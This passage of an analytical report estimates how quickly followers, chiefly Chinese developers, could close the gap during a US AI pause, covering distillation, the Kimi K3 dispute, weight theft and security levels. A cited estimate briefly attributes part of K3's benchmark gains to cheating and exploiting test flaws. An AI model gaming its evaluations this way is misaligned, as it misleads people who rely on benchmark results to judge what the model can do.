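The developer sends prompts to the teacher, often repeating each one several times. The prompts cover the skills the developer wants the student to learn, such as solving programming problems or doing office tasks that require software tools. The developer then discards bad responses, such as programs that fail their tests, and trains the student to predict the rest word by word.

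Responses that include reasoning are the most valuable because they show the student model how to break up a problem and catch a mistake, in addition to giving the result. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* describes distillation as a shortcut to this kind of reasoning text. Closed developers often show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, which makes the shortcut less useful but doesn't eliminate it.

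The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts at problems, and the developer then uses those grades to train the student. This corrects the student's own mistakes instead of training it to copy text it would never have written. In Alibaba's experiments with its Qwen3 models, a student trained this way solved 74.4% of the problems on AIME 2024, a competition-level mathematics exam, against 55.0% for one that only copied. But Alibaba owned the teacher and could read the probabilities it gave to each possible next word. A customer of a closed service usually gets only text, so would probably gain less.

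Distillation does not replace *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many problems that a program can check and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), whose author works at the AI company Zyphra, argues that the big jumps in ability come from reinforcement learning. On this account, a teacher's examples mostly provide a "cold start", meaning that they get the student to succeed sometimes, so that reinforcement learning has successes to build on. A developer without a teacher can get there by sampling many answers from its own model and training on the best ones, but this takes more compute. The harder work is building varied tasks that the model can't cheat on and reliable programs to check the results, and a teacher's answers provide neither. Epoch AI also expects followers to need their own reinforcement learning, even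 if distillation helps.

### What controlled experiments show

DeepSeek ran the best-known experiment when it released R1, using R1's responses to train several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models. The table gives the scores on AIME, MATH (a set of somewhat easier mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond, the science test. Active parameters are the numbers a model uses for each word it produces. R1 has many more parameters in total.

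| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student reached about 91% of the teacher's score on AIME and 87% on GPQA. The smallest reached 36% on AIME and 47% on GPQA, but 86% on MATH, which is easier. Small students can therefore do easier problems almost as well as the teacher, but they do much worse on hard ones.

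DeepSeek also tested how well a student would do without a teacher, by training the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning alone. That version scored 47.0% on AIME, 91.6% on MATH and 55.0% on GPQA. The teacher therefore added about 26 points on AIME, the hardest mathematics test, but only 3 on MATH and 7 on GPQA. More reinforcement learning might have narrowed the difference, but it would have cost more. DeepSeek also trained a full-sized model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning with no worked examples. The Zyphra author calls this method less efficient and its result "slightly wonky", but it worked, so a developer that loses its teacher can still build a reasoning model.

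Comparing distillation with a compute gap requires converting its benefit into compute saved. When Epoch AI tried this, the answer depended heavily on the test. On GPQA, the distilled Qwen models did as well as models that had used several times as much compute in *pre-training*, the expensive initial phase. On MATH, they did as well as models that had used at least hundreds of times as much. Epoch AI distrusts both estimates because they differ so much, and looked for evidence from broader sets of tests.

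One such case is Olmo 3, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit. It beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of the training recipe, so it could have contributed at most a factor of six. Another case is OpenAI's "mini" models, which are distilled from its larger ones. Judging by how fast they run, they probably have several times fewer parameters, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge.

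From this, Epoch AI concludes that distillation could let a follower come very close to broad frontier capability with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less, though it calls this a weak guess. Olmo 3 needed less training data and the mini models needed fewer parameters, but neither saving translates directly into compute. Most of the evidence also comes from students much smaller than their teachers. A follower trying to match the frontier would train a very large student, which would have more capacity to learn what the teacher can do.

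### The campaigns that American companies have reported

Anthropic made the most detailed public accusation on 23 February 2026. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate method, which leading companies routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models. It objected that the three companies had broken its terms of service and its ban on access from certain regions.

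*Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* breaks the total down by company. The amount of text produced matters more than the number of exchanges. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. If the other two companies' exchanges were equally long, the amounts would be roughly as follows.

| Company | Exchanges | Skills targeted | Approximate tokens |
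|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, coordinating tools | 100 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning by agents, tool use, coding | 26 billion |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning | 1.2 billion |

Around 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model. MiniMax would have had 25 times that amount, or about 100 billion tokens, which Lambert thinks could meaningfully improve a model's later training. Moonshot would have had more than six times the R1 amount. DeepSeek would have had less than a third of it, which seems too little to explain much of its progress. However, these figures cover only the exchanges that Anthropic detected on its own service, and DeepSeek may also have used other companies' models. Just Security reports that in the same month OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had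 found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

The US government took up the complaint on April 23, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mostly based in China, of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation. AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reports that he promised to work with American companies to identify distillation. According to ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*, he described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaks that exposed proprietary information. Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026) reports that by September federal agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts said distillation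 was not the only explanation for their progress.

All this evidence comes from the companies that complain of distillation or from a government that supports them, and outsiders can't inspect the account logs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of evidence from China itself, covering more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters found Chinese organisations using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to make up for a shortage of chips. The review makes it hard to doubt that the practice is common, but neither the documents nor the account logs can establish how much it improves the resulting models.

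One way to estimate the gain is to ask what Chinese developers would use instead of the leaders' outputs. The Zyphra piece points out that American companies also buy worked examples, by paying human experts through firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor. China has plenty of experts, so on this view its developers distil because it is cheaper and less trouble than managing people. Interconnected is less optimistic about the alternative, reporting that one Chinese team tried domestic data vendors and found the quality so poor that the effort was a waste of time. One team's experience is weak evidence, but it suggests that suddenly losing access to the leaders' outputs would slow Chinese developers for a while, even if they could eventually build a data industry of their own.

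### The dispute over Kimi K3

The argument grew much more heated after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that on 22 July Kratsios accused the company of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it a "heist". The White House also alleged that Moonshot had used banned chips in Thailand, which would have added to its compute whether or not it distilled anything.

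Moonshot had rejected a milder version of the charge the day before. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited the company's own designs. He said that a new *optimiser*, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers during training, got as much out of 20 trillion tokens of data as others would get out of 40 trillion. Moonshot says its design changes together made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its earlier K2 model. If that is accurate, its own design changes saved roughly as much compute as the low end of what Epoch AI expects distillation to save.

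After Kratsios's accusation, the Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied sarcastically that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. This timing doesn't rule out training on Fable's outputs, because a developer can finish the expensive pre-training first and use the teacher's outputs only in the last few weeks. scaling01 also dates Fable 5's launch earlier, to 37 days before K3's. Moonshot could also have learned from older Claude models, which had been available for longer. Xian's dates do make it very unlikely that Fable 5 accounts for most of K3's ability, which was built up over months of training.

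Other critics objected to the word "stealing", because nobody holds copyright in a model's output, or complained that the officials had published no evidence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

Independent users did find traces of Claude in K3. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, collected several of them:

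- One tester found that the model identified itself as Claude about one time in ten.
- Another noticed that its reasoning follows Claude's pattern, for example by ending with decisions about formatting.
- The researcher Jan Betley found that K3, like Claude, gives a lower probability that an "AI bubble" will burst when the question concerns investing in Anthropic.

The first of these is weak evidence by itself, because the internet is full of Claude's text, so any developer's training data will contain some. The shared habits of reasoning and the odd bias are harder to explain as coincidence. thezvi concludes that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3 but is "nothing close to the whole story".

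Several people in the industry reached a similar view based on the model's quality. The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, who wrote that the results seemed impossible to explain by distillation alone. Anastasios Angelopoulos runs Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes. He told The Information that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. K3 had just taken first place on Arena's coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5, the model it was allegedly distilled from.

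### Whether a student can beat its teacher

The April memorandum asserted that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day with results from a private test in which a model has to find and exploit ten security flaws without help. His team had found the flaws in real systems, and one of them allowed an attacker to take over accounts at a major American bank. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus both outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, from which Z.ai had allegedly distilled GLM 5.1. A Qwen model small enough to run on a laptop in compressed form also beat Opus 4.6 in some scenarios.

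Since the flaws were not public, the Chinese developers could hardly have trained on them. However, the test had only ten scenarios, and Lebovic does not claim that these models are better in general. Two newer American models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, beat GLM 5.1 on the same test. The comparison also assumes that the allegation is true. If Z.ai learned little from Opus 4.6, the result is not an example of a model outperforming the one it learned from.

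Still, a student model can surpass its teacher. The developer can keep only the teacher's best responses, take examples from several teachers with different strengths, and then improve the student with its own reinforcement learning. During a pause, followers that distil the leader's last model can therefore go beyond it wherever they have good tasks of their own to train on. Finding security flaws is well suited to this because a program can check whether an attack worked.

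### How much of the followers' progress is borrowed

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the present lag matters less for pacing than what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down. To answer that, they divide Chinese capabilities into two components. *Homegrown* capabilities come from domestic compute, talent and data. *US-derived* ones come from smuggled compute, distillation, training tasks bought from American suppliers, espionage, researchers returning from the United States, and the help that American models give to Chinese researchers. They single out distillation because it plausibly has a large effect and would be relatively easy to reduce.

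Their division is close to the one between own and borrowed progress, but differs on smuggled chips. These chips are American in origin, but a pause by American developers would not stop them from working or stop smugglers from bringing in more. An estimate of what a pause changes should therefore count them as part of the followers' own progress.

Gavin Leech, an independent AI researcher, made the best-known attempt to put numbers on the components. He estimated what had contributed to Kimi K3's "outsized benchmark gains", meaning the amount by which its scores beat expectations:

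| Contribution | Share |
|---|---|
| Training aimed at benchmarks | 25% |
| Training aimed at common uses, with shallow generalisation | 20% |
| Cheating and exploiting flaws in the tests | 20% |
| Distillation from Claude | 15% |
| Innovations that Western developers did not already have | 10% |
| General ability that carries over to unfamiliar tasks | 10% |

Leech's percentages are a guess, and they divide up only the unexpected part of K3's scores, so they don't mean that 15% of its capability came from Claude. His list also includes a good deal that isn't real capability. Without the 65% in the first three rows, distillation accounts for 15 of the remaining 35 points, or about 43%. The same guess can therefore support the view that distillation is a minor factor or that it is a major one.

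Leech also split the 15 points by method, attributing 3 to copying Claude's outputs, 5 to Moonshot's own synthetic data with leading models as graders, and 7 to having such models pick the student's best attempts. On this estimate, most of the benefit comes from using leading models as judges. A judge's reply can be as short as a score, so counting the tokens a follower collects may understate how much it gains.

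Comparing the stages of K3's training gives another rough estimate. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, judged its pre-training to be about eight months behind the leaders' in quality, while thezvi's median guess for the whole model was six months. This suggests that later training made up about two months, and thezvi thinks distillation was part of the reason. Distillation would then have contributed less than two months, though it could have contributed more if Moonshot also used American models' text in pre-training. Both figures are rough, so the two-month difference could also be noise.

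Epoch AI's several-fold saving implies a larger effect. If distillation cuts the compute needed to match the leader's last model by a factor *d*, a follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's compute can afford the run after

t = ln(10 ÷ d) ÷ ln(g × a) years,

where *g* and *a* are again the yearly growth in its compute and the yearly improvement in methods. Doubling compute each year, with methods improving three- to sixfold, gives the following times in months.

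| Saving from distillation | Methods improve 3-fold | Methods improve 6-fold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 11 |
| 3-fold | 8 | 6 |
| 5-fold | 5 | 3 |

A threefold saving shortens the wait by five to seven months, leaving six to eight. That fits the seven months followers would need at their recent speed, which includes any gains from training on the leaders' outputs. A threefold saving therefore looks reasonable, though other combinations of inputs would fit as well. A fivefold saving seems too high, because followers would then have been catching up much faster than they have.

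This estimate differs from the one based on K3's training partly because they measure different things. Greenblatt and thezvi compared a follower with leaders that were still releasing new models, so Moonshot had only weeks to learn from each model before the next one came out. The formula assumes that the leader has stopped, which gives the follower as long as it needs to learn what it can from the last model. The benefit during a pause should therefore be larger than the benefit so far, and about threefold is a sensible central guess. The true benefit could be close to nothing if the Zyphra author is right about how easily developers can replace a teacher model.

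Leaders also borrow from followers. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. A paused leader could learn from its followers' releases once it resumed, which would help it regain some of its lead.

### What a pause does to distillation

Suppose the leader stops training new models but keeps selling access to its last one. At first the follower's model is much weaker, and a large share of the leader's model's responses contain something it couldn't have produced. As the follower's model approaches the same level, more of those responses are about as good as its own, and the gain from training on them shrinks towards zero. Distillation can therefore get a follower to the level of the leader's last model several months earlier, but does little to speed up its progress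 after that.

The leader's model would stay useful in other ways for somewhat longer. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a model can grade a student slightly better than itself. Followers could also keep using the leader's model to write code and run experiments, the last item on tilmanr and Schaeffer's list. This would stop helping once they had equally good models of their own.

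mtslive, in *America First*, draws a hopeful conclusion from this dependence. If Chinese developers advance largely by learning from public American models, then American companies could slow progress worldwide by slowing down themselves, without any treaty. The author admits that this is speculation and suggests measuring what proportion of each foreign release depends on American models. The argument is sound for capabilities beyond the current frontier, but it does not protect the leader's existing head start. The argument also leans on Leech's breakdown, which is too rough to carry much weight and gives distillation only a modest share of K3's extra gains.

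Thezvi suggests another reason followers might slow down near the leader's level. He thinks China has chosen fast following, and that switching to leading would be a huge, difficult and expensive change that would take a while even if America fully paused. Nobody has yet seen a major Chinese developer make this switch across the board, so it is hard to say whether it would take months or years.

If a leader keeps training but withholds its new models, followers can't train on those models' outputs. Refusals might have a similar effect on a small scale. K3 was weaker at hacking than its general coding ability suggested, and one user quoted by thezvi wondered whether safeguards on frontier models make such skills hard to distil, but thought limited reasoning ability was a more likely cause. If safeguards did hold K3 back, the effect was brief, since K3.1 Pro, released in October, roughly matched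 Mythos 5. Moonshot saw hacking ability rise during general coding and security training, so a follower can apparently develop the skill without learning it from another model's outputs.

Ending public access would stop followers from collecting new responses from the leader's models, but they would keep the ones they already had. A few billion tokens of text fit on an ordinary hard disk, and developers can reuse them to train every later student model. Followers also distil from one another, so a skill that one follower has copied from Claude can reach the others through that follower's open-weight releases. Ending public access therefore slows followers most if it happens before or soon after the leader's best model goes on sale.

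## Estimating losses through theft, leaks and departing staff

A leader that withdraws its best model from the public can still lose the model or the knowledge behind it. Someone could steal the weights from the company's servers, code and documents describing its methods could leak, and its researchers could resign. These losses would help a follower in different ways and by different amounts.

### What a follower gains from each kind of loss

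A follower that obtains the leader's weights can use the finished model as soon as it loads them onto suitable chips. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research institute RAND, points out that the recipient can run the model, train it further and profit from it without doing its own research. The follower's delay in matching that model's abilities could fall from months to weeks or days.

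Running a model takes far less compute than training it. If a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, the weights fill about 1,000 gigabytes. Eight Nvidia H200 chips, the usual number in one server, have slightly more memory than that, so one or two servers would be enough to start. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, and generating text takes about two. If the leader trained its model on 20 trillion tokens, the thief could generate 200 billion tokens with

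(2 × 0.2 trillion) ÷ (6 × 20 trillion) ≈ 0.3%

of the original pre-training compute. Generation uses chips less efficiently than training does, so the real share would be higher, but still small.

A shortage of chips would limit how many copies of the stolen model the thief could run at once. That limit matters a lot for automated research, because a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could run only about a tenth as many AI researchers. It matters much less for hacking, since a full simulated attack in UK AISI's tests cost less than $100.

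The thief could also improve the model through further training, as Z.ai and Moonshot did with their own base models. It could distil the model more effectively than a customer can, because it would see the probability of every possible next word. But it would still need its own compute to train a bigger successor from scratch. Stolen weights therefore eliminate the wait to match the leader's last model but only shorten the wait for the next one.

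Algorithmic secrets improve every model the follower trains after obtaining them, but they do not give it a finished model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen the technique before it was published could have made each of their later models much more useful. A thief needs enough compute, data and skilled engineers to apply such a secret, but one who lacks them could sell it to someone who has them.

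The effect on the lag depends on how far ahead the leader's unpublished methods are. If methods improve threefold a year, a one-year lead in methods would triple the follower's disadvantage, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would in effect start 30-fold behind. The table shows how long the follower would need to match a paused leader if, each year, its compute doubles and its methods improve three- to sixfold.

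| Leader's lead in methods | Months to match if the methods stay secret | Months to match if the follower steals them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11–15 | 11–15 |
| Half a year (1.7-fold) | 14–19 | 11–15 |
| One year (3-fold) | 16–23 | 11–15 |

The estimate of 11 to 15 months already assumes that both sides have equally good methods, so stolen secrets do not shorten it. That assumption fits the followers' past lag, which suggests that the leaders' methods are only slightly better or that followers soon make up for the difference. Some methods are also hard to hide, because outsiders can notice the general idea of a reasoning model by using one, and others may independently discover a technique within weeks.

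Even without copying any files, departing employees take much of the same knowledge with them, along with a sense of which experiments failed. RAND's researchers consulted 20 experts, who rated leaks through people as highly feasible for attackers of every skill level. Some thought an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call.

The time saved by one hire is hard to estimate. Outsiders needed roughly four to seven months to reproduce AlphaFold 2 and o1 without inside help, so an experienced hire might save a few months on a similar breakthrough.

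### How well the leaders protect their models

The usual measure of weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), an earlier RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a company could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the company can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
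| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The levels cover physical theft and bribery as well as hacking. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct kinds of attack. A company has to defend against every kind that its likely attackers can carry out.

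The leading companies appear to be around level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026, in which two people familiar with security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security practices, said the same on the record. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

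Anthropic's own account weakens that objection. In a risk report in August, the company wrote that its security was not good enough for models at or above the level of Claude Opus 4. It described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer met the standard and that it was investing heavily to get there. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness, so this is better evidence than the anonymous sources, and it supports the same conclusion.

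Secrets in code may be at least as exposed as weights. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code during security testing in September. AI companies are responding partly by recruiting people who know how spies work. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is among them, hiring from the CIA.

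### Known cases

The best-known leak of model weights is that of LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced on 24 February 2023. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, but about a week later someone posted a public download link. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not recall the ones already in circulation, and hobbyists were soon running the smallest version on laptops. In July, Meta published the weights of its successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use. The leak spread a capable model very widely, but it did not bring anyone to the frontier of AI capability, which OpenAI advanced in March when it released GPT-4.

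Mistral, a French developer, lost control of a model in a similar way in January 2024. Its chief executive confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed version of an unpublished model. In both cases the developer had already shared the weights with outsiders, so neither leak shows that anyone broke through a leading company's security.

The best-documented theft of AI secrets was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. Over the same period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another.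 He told potential investors that he could build such a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out all the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The trade-secret convictions stood. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him in October.

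The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet Ding kept copying files for almost a year. A disciplined insider working for an intelligence agency would presumably do better. Unlike a training method, the files Ding took would mainly help a follower build and use large clusters of chips, which is where Chinese developers are weakest.

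AI companies also accuse one another. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had taken confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI. In September xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to obtain trade secrets. A judge dismissed the second complaint in February 2026 because it did not describe misconduct by OpenAI, but allowed xAI to file a new version. Courts usually work too slowly to protect a lead of a few months. Ding, for example, was convicted almost three years after his last upload.

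As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights from a leading developer. The US government's accusations against Chinese developers in April and July concerned distillation and banned chips.

This silence is weak evidence that no theft has happened. A skilled intruder can copy the weights without altering the original file, so the owner may never notice, as SecurityWeek pointed out in its coverage of the 2024 RAND report. A company that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and the thief also wants the theft kept secret. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions of the company's technology. The public learned of the breach from press reports more than a year later.

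A simple calculation shows how little the silence should change anyone's mind. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a theft has occurred, and that the public would have heard about a theft with a probability of 25%. Having heard nothing, this person should lower the estimate only to

(0.20 × 0.75) ÷ (1 − 0.20 × 0.25) ≈ 16%.

Both inputs are invented, but the result stays close to the starting estimate whenever thefts are unlikely to become public. The followers' measured lag is somewhat better evidence. If a Chinese company had built its products on a stolen frontier model, its releases should have done much better on secret test questions than they did. This is evidence against theft for commercial use, but it can't show whether a government has stolen a model and kept it for its own hackers.

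### How a pause changes the risk

Without a pause, a stolen model loses much of its value within months because the leader soon has a better one. During a pause it stays at the frontier until the leader resumes or a follower overtakes it. The thief also has longer to try. If the chance of a successful theft is *h* per year, the chance over *t* years is

1 − (1 − *h*)ᵗ.

With *h* at 20%, again only for illustration, the chance of theft is 11% over six months, 20% over one year and 36% over two. A follower that would need 13 months by itself would match the leader's model after about 11 and a half months on average. This average is a poor guide to planning because either no theft occurs and the follower needs the full 13 months, or a theft ends the wait early.

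The risk per year may change. It may rise if the leader withholds a finished model, which is a more attractive target. But a model that nobody is using would be much harder to steal if the leader disconnected it and kept it in secure storage. That isn't possible if the leader wants to spend the pause studying the model's behaviour, because researchers would need regular access.

A pause also gives the leader time to improve its security, which was one reason for Anthropic's training delay. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think developers could start now on the level 3 measures for protecting secrets, such as dividing up their networks and running programmes to detect disloyal insiders. Levels 4 and 5 may require isolated buildings, government-style vetting, limits on travel and remote work, and years of preparation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft set of requirements for the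 highest level, has a target date of 2028 or 2029. A six-month pause could plausibly bring a company up to level 3, but the states most interested in its weights would still be able to break in.

The strictest measures slow down research because they stop colleagues from freely sharing ideas. This is a serious drawback for a company in a race, but much less of one for a company that has already decided to slow down. A pause may therefore be the least disruptive time to adopt them.

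Staff losses could get worse during a pause. Researchers who joined a company to build the most capable models may not want to spend a year waiting, and a developer that is still training can offer them money and interesting work. What departing researchers know would also stay current for longer than usual, since the company they left has paused. Others may stay because they support the pause, particularly if the company gives them safety or security problems to work on.

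The loss from departing staff depends heavily on who pauses. If one American company stops alone, its researchers can join a domestic rival without moving, and California, where many of the leading developers are based, generally does not enforce agreements that bar employees from working for competitors. If the law stops every American developer, domestic rivals can't use what new hires know for large training runs, so only researchers who move abroad would help the followers. Fewer would probably leave, but a handful of senior researchers could pass on the most important methods.

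## Calculating the gap at the end of a pause

During a pause, a follower's own research and what it borrows from the leader both shrink the gap. A simple model combining the two gives a rough estimate of how much of the lead remains after a given number of months. The model is only an illustration. It leaves out a great deal and nobody has tested it against data, but it shows which assumptions matter most.

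### How the model works

The model measures capability in months of the leader's normal progress. A gap of four means the leader is ahead by the progress it normally makes in four months. The leader's speed, *p*, is 1 before the pause and 0 in a full halt.

The follower's speed is

h + kG,

where *h* is its own progress, *G* is the current gap, and *kG* is its borrowed progress. Borrowing depends on the gap because, as with distillation, there is less to gain from the leader as the follower catches up. The gap therefore changes each month by

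p − h − kG.

Suppose the gap was steady at *G*₀ before the pause. The follower must then have been moving as fast as the leader, so h + kG₀ = 1, and

k = (1 − h) ÷ G₀.

For example, if the lag is four months and half the follower's progress is its own, *k* is 0.125. The follower closes an eighth of the gap each month by borrowing.

### A full halt

If the leader stops completely but followers can still learn from its existing models, they draw level after

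t = (1/k) ln(1 + kG₀/h) months.

With a four-month lag and *h* at 0.5, this is 8 × ln 2, or about 5.5 months. The table gives other cases.

| Follower's own progress (*h*) | Months to parity, 4-month lag | Months to parity, 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 11.1 |
| 0.2 | 8.0 | 16.1 |

Doubling the lag doubles the time in every row. Because kG₀ equals 1 − h, the formula simplifies to

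t = G₀ × ln(1/h) ÷ (1 − h),

so the time is always the lag multiplied by a number that depends only on *h*. That number is about 1.1 for a follower that does most of its own work and about 2 for one that mostly borrows.

The current lag alone is therefore not enough to work out how long the leader can pause before the follower catches up. A leader four months ahead of a heavy borrower has 8.0 months before parity, while a leader eight months ahead of a largely independent follower has only 8.9, although its lead is twice as long. This supports tilmanr and Schaeffer's objection to judging a slowdown by the current lag.

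The share of progress that the follower makes on its own matters much less in a short pause. On the first day, the follower still moves at its old speed, however much of its progress is borrowed from the leader. The share starts to matter only as the gap closes and there is less to borrow. If the follower starts eight months behind, the leader's remaining lead would be as follows.

| *h* | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
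|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.1 months | 2.4 months | Follower ahead by 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 months | 3.0 months | Follower ahead by 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 5.4 months | 3.5 months | 1.0 month |

The last column assumes that once a follower catches up, it continues at speed *h* because it can no longer borrow from the leader. The disputed effect of distillation changes the gap by about a week after a three-month halt, but determines who is ahead after a twelve-month halt.

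Few leaders would want to pause until parity, because that would use up their whole lead. A leader that wants to resume with at least a two-month lead can pause for 6.5 to 9.2 months if it starts eight months ahead, but for only 2.1 to 2.6 months if it starts four months ahead. The length of such a pause depends more on the starting lag than on *h*.

Earlier estimates of compute and algorithmic progress give a rough value for *h*. If the leader's training compute normally grows fivefold a year, the follower's doubles, and both improve their methods threefold, the follower's effective compute grows sixfold a year and the leader's fifteenfold. The follower's own speed is then

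ln 6 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.66

of the leader's. With sixfold progress in methods it is 0.73. If the follower's methods would improve only twofold a year without the leader's ideas, *h* falls to between 0.4 and 0.5. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* supports a high value, since its author strongly disagrees that Chinese progress would slow substantially without access to American models.

With values from 0.4 to 0.7, the follower catches up in about 5 to 6 months if it starts four months behind, and in about 10 to 12 months if it starts eight months behind. The second estimate is longer than the six to eight months calculated earlier from a threefold saving through distillation. The earlier calculation applied the full saving until the follower caught up, whereas here borrowing fades as the gap closes. The actual time may fall between the two estimates, because a follower also has more time to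 learn from an AI model that nobody is replacing.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

A leader that merely slows down keeps producing new models for followers to learn from, but it may also keep part of its lead indefinitely. If its speed *p* is greater than *h*, the gap settles at

G₀ × (p − h) ÷ (1 − h).

At half speed, with a four-month lag, the result depends heavily on *h*:

| *h* | 4-month lag, leader at half speed | 8-month lag, leader at half speed |
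|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Parity after about 10 months | Parity after about 20 months |
| 0.5 | Gap halves every 5.5 months | Gap halves every 11 months |
| 0.2 | Lasting lead of 1.5 months | Lasting lead of 3 months |

Pacing could therefore continue for years if the follower mostly borrows from the leader, because slowing the leader also slows the follower. Pacing only postpones parity with a more independent follower.

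The same equation gives the speed at which a leader can hold a particular lead. To keep half of its original lead, the leader has to move at (1 + *h*)/2 of its normal speed. That is 60% if *h* is 0.2, 75% if it is 0.5 and 90% if it is 0.8. If *h* is about 0.7, a leader that wants to keep half its lead permanently can slow down by only about 15%. Any larger slowdown would have to be temporary, or other measures would have to slow the followers.

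### Theft, chips and unreleased models

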